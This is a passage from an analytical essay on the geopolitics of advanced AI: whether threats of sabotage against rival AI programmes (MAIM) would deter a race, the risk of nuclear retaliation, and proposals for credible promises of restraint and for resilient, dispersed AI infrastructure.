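The best reply to the objection is in the fourth row. A state that takes loss of control seriously is gambling to win something that may turn out to be a catastrophe. Abecassis adds that governments often dislike risk and may refuse a gamble that looks good on average. He also warns that leaders who fear being dominated by a rival may accept risks they would normally avoid.

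The last row illustrates another of his arguments. If sabotage cannot make failure nearly certain, rivals have to threaten further punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. These threats restore deterrence in theory, but they also bring back the danger of a general war, which MAIM's supporters hoped to avoid by relying on sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could be useful even if a state raced anyway. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all inspections and negotiations, other governments would have good evidence of its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of warnings and inspections, but it is a much weaker claim than the original forecast that no great power would dare to try.

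### Retaliation by a nuclear-armed state

In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites but did not attack, even though China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles. A government planning to bomb Chinese or American data centres today would face a far larger nuclear force. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". But they think a government might risk war if it could see an intelligence explosion under way, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

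The Cuban missile crisis is an imperfect precedent for AI. The Soviet missiles were recognisable weapons and were outside Soviet territory, and Kennedy chose a blockade that gave Khrushchev time to back down. A government could not blockade a training run, and the data centres would be on the rival's own soil.

The delay calculation can show how small the risk of nuclear retaliation would have to be for an attack to be worthwhile. An attack with a 70 per cent chance of gaining nine months gains about half a year on average. Suppose nuclear retaliation would do as much harm as 100 years of delay would do good. The attack is then worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below about 0.5 per cent, even if the attack does no other harm. If each year of delay is ten times as valuable, the limit rises to about 5 per cent.

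People often disagree about bombing data centres because they disagree about how much that year is worth. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will value that extra time enormously, and so may accept a risk of nuclear war that others consider insane. But this reasoning cannot justify an American attack meant to preserve an American lead, because on this view an American superintelligence would be just as dangerous.

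Covert sabotage is less likely than an open attack to bring nuclear retaliation, and a state could repeat it. The victim might not know it had been attacked. But complex computer systems also fail by accident, so a government that expected sabotage might blame a rival for an ordinary fault. The victim could also respond with sabotage of its own. China had no means of attacking American nuclear plants in 1964, but China and the United States can now each try to sabotage the other's data centres, and the United States has more of them to protect.

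### Would other powers accept it?

Kennedy hoped that Soviet consent would make an attack on China less dangerous. A state attacking a rival's AI programme today would have no obvious partner of that kind, because the second-strongest AI power would be the target. The attacker would still want its allies to support it and other governments not to help the target.

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the coercion comes from the state that seeks total dominance, while its rivals are trying to preserve a balance of power. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand the danger, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

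Governments came to accept nuclear deterrence, under which each side kept its weapons and neither attacked the other. Accepting preventive attacks on another country's computers would be a much bigger change. The Security Council condemned Israel for bombing a reactor that many governments suspected Iraq wanted for weapons. Bombing data centres that also served banks, hospitals and foreign companies would be harder to justify.

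The risk of losing control of AI might change this. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's allies would be alarmed if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. An attack to prevent a shared danger would probably find more support than one to protect a national lead, but only if the attacker had stopped such work itself. Otherwise the country attacked could dismiss the strike as an attempt to keep a monopoly, as a Chinese ambassador dismissed the test ban in 1963.

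### Promises of restraint

Several papers from 2026 look for ways to make an attack unnecessary. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that if the United States gets powerful AI well before anyone else, its adversaries might fear for their survival and attack first. They suggest that the United States prevent this by convincing other countries that it would not use its advantage to destroy or subjugate them, which they call "trampling". They argue that this would benefit the United States, since a war with a near-equal rival would be terrible even for the winner.

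This is the commitment problem, and Patell and Guest do not claim to have fully solved it. They identify two difficulties. The first is that a promise that binds the United States now may not bind it after it has become much stronger. A government can "tie its hands" by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, but embarrassment matters little compared with the prospect of world domination. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had a decisive advantage and then break its word. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

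The second difficulty is that intentions change. A rival might believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change anyone who held it. No American president has had such power, so their past restraint is weak evidence of how a president would use it.

Their case for restraint is stronger when the rival has doubts. It may not be sure that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it for conquest. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 30, 50 and 40 per cent. The danger of conquest is then 6 per cent. If the rival would lose the equivalent of 5 per cent of what it has at stake by attacking, and an attack would certainly remove the danger, it has a reason to attack. An American policy that halved the rival's estimate that the United States would use AI for conquest, from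 40 per cent to 20, would cut the danger to 3 per cent and remove that reason. A promise of restraint therefore does not have to be fully believable to prevent a war. It may not have to last for ever either, because the rival may expect to catch up.

Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling difficult or impossible. These come closer to solving the commitment problem because they limit what the stronger state can do, rather than relying on its goodwill. They consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that tell AI models how to behave, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. A written rule would probably reassure few rivals by itself, since a government could secretly train a model without it. Hardware limits would be more convincing if foreign inspectors could check them. Some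 of their other ideas depend on technology that does not yet exist.

### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He does not expect the promise to be enough, so he combines it with better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection against attacks and accidents. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium". In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

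The nuclear analogy fits this proposal fairly well. Submarines and missile silos made a first strike less attractive by reducing what it could achieve, and dispersed data centres would do the same for an attack on AI. If both countries could also protect their nuclear forces, the weaker one could still retaliate, which addresses the commitment problem more directly than a pledge because neither would need to trust the other's promises about superintelligence.

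But hiding a data centre may let a country pull further ahead in AI, whereas putting a missile in a silo preserves its ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secret and heavily protected race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation". Mazarr wants states to hide and disperse parts of their AI systems and also to learn as much as possible about each other's progress, but these aims conflict. Resilience is safest if the leading state protects its AI programme without hiding the evidence its rival needs to stay calm.

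Neither restraint nor resilience deals with an AI that its own developers cannot control. Even if China believed every American promise, it might still fear an accident with American AI. Rendall and colleagues therefore want the United States to put more effort into AI safety, both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to join. American safety work would reduce the danger to China even if the two governments did not trust each other, though Chinese officials would need some way to see that it was working.
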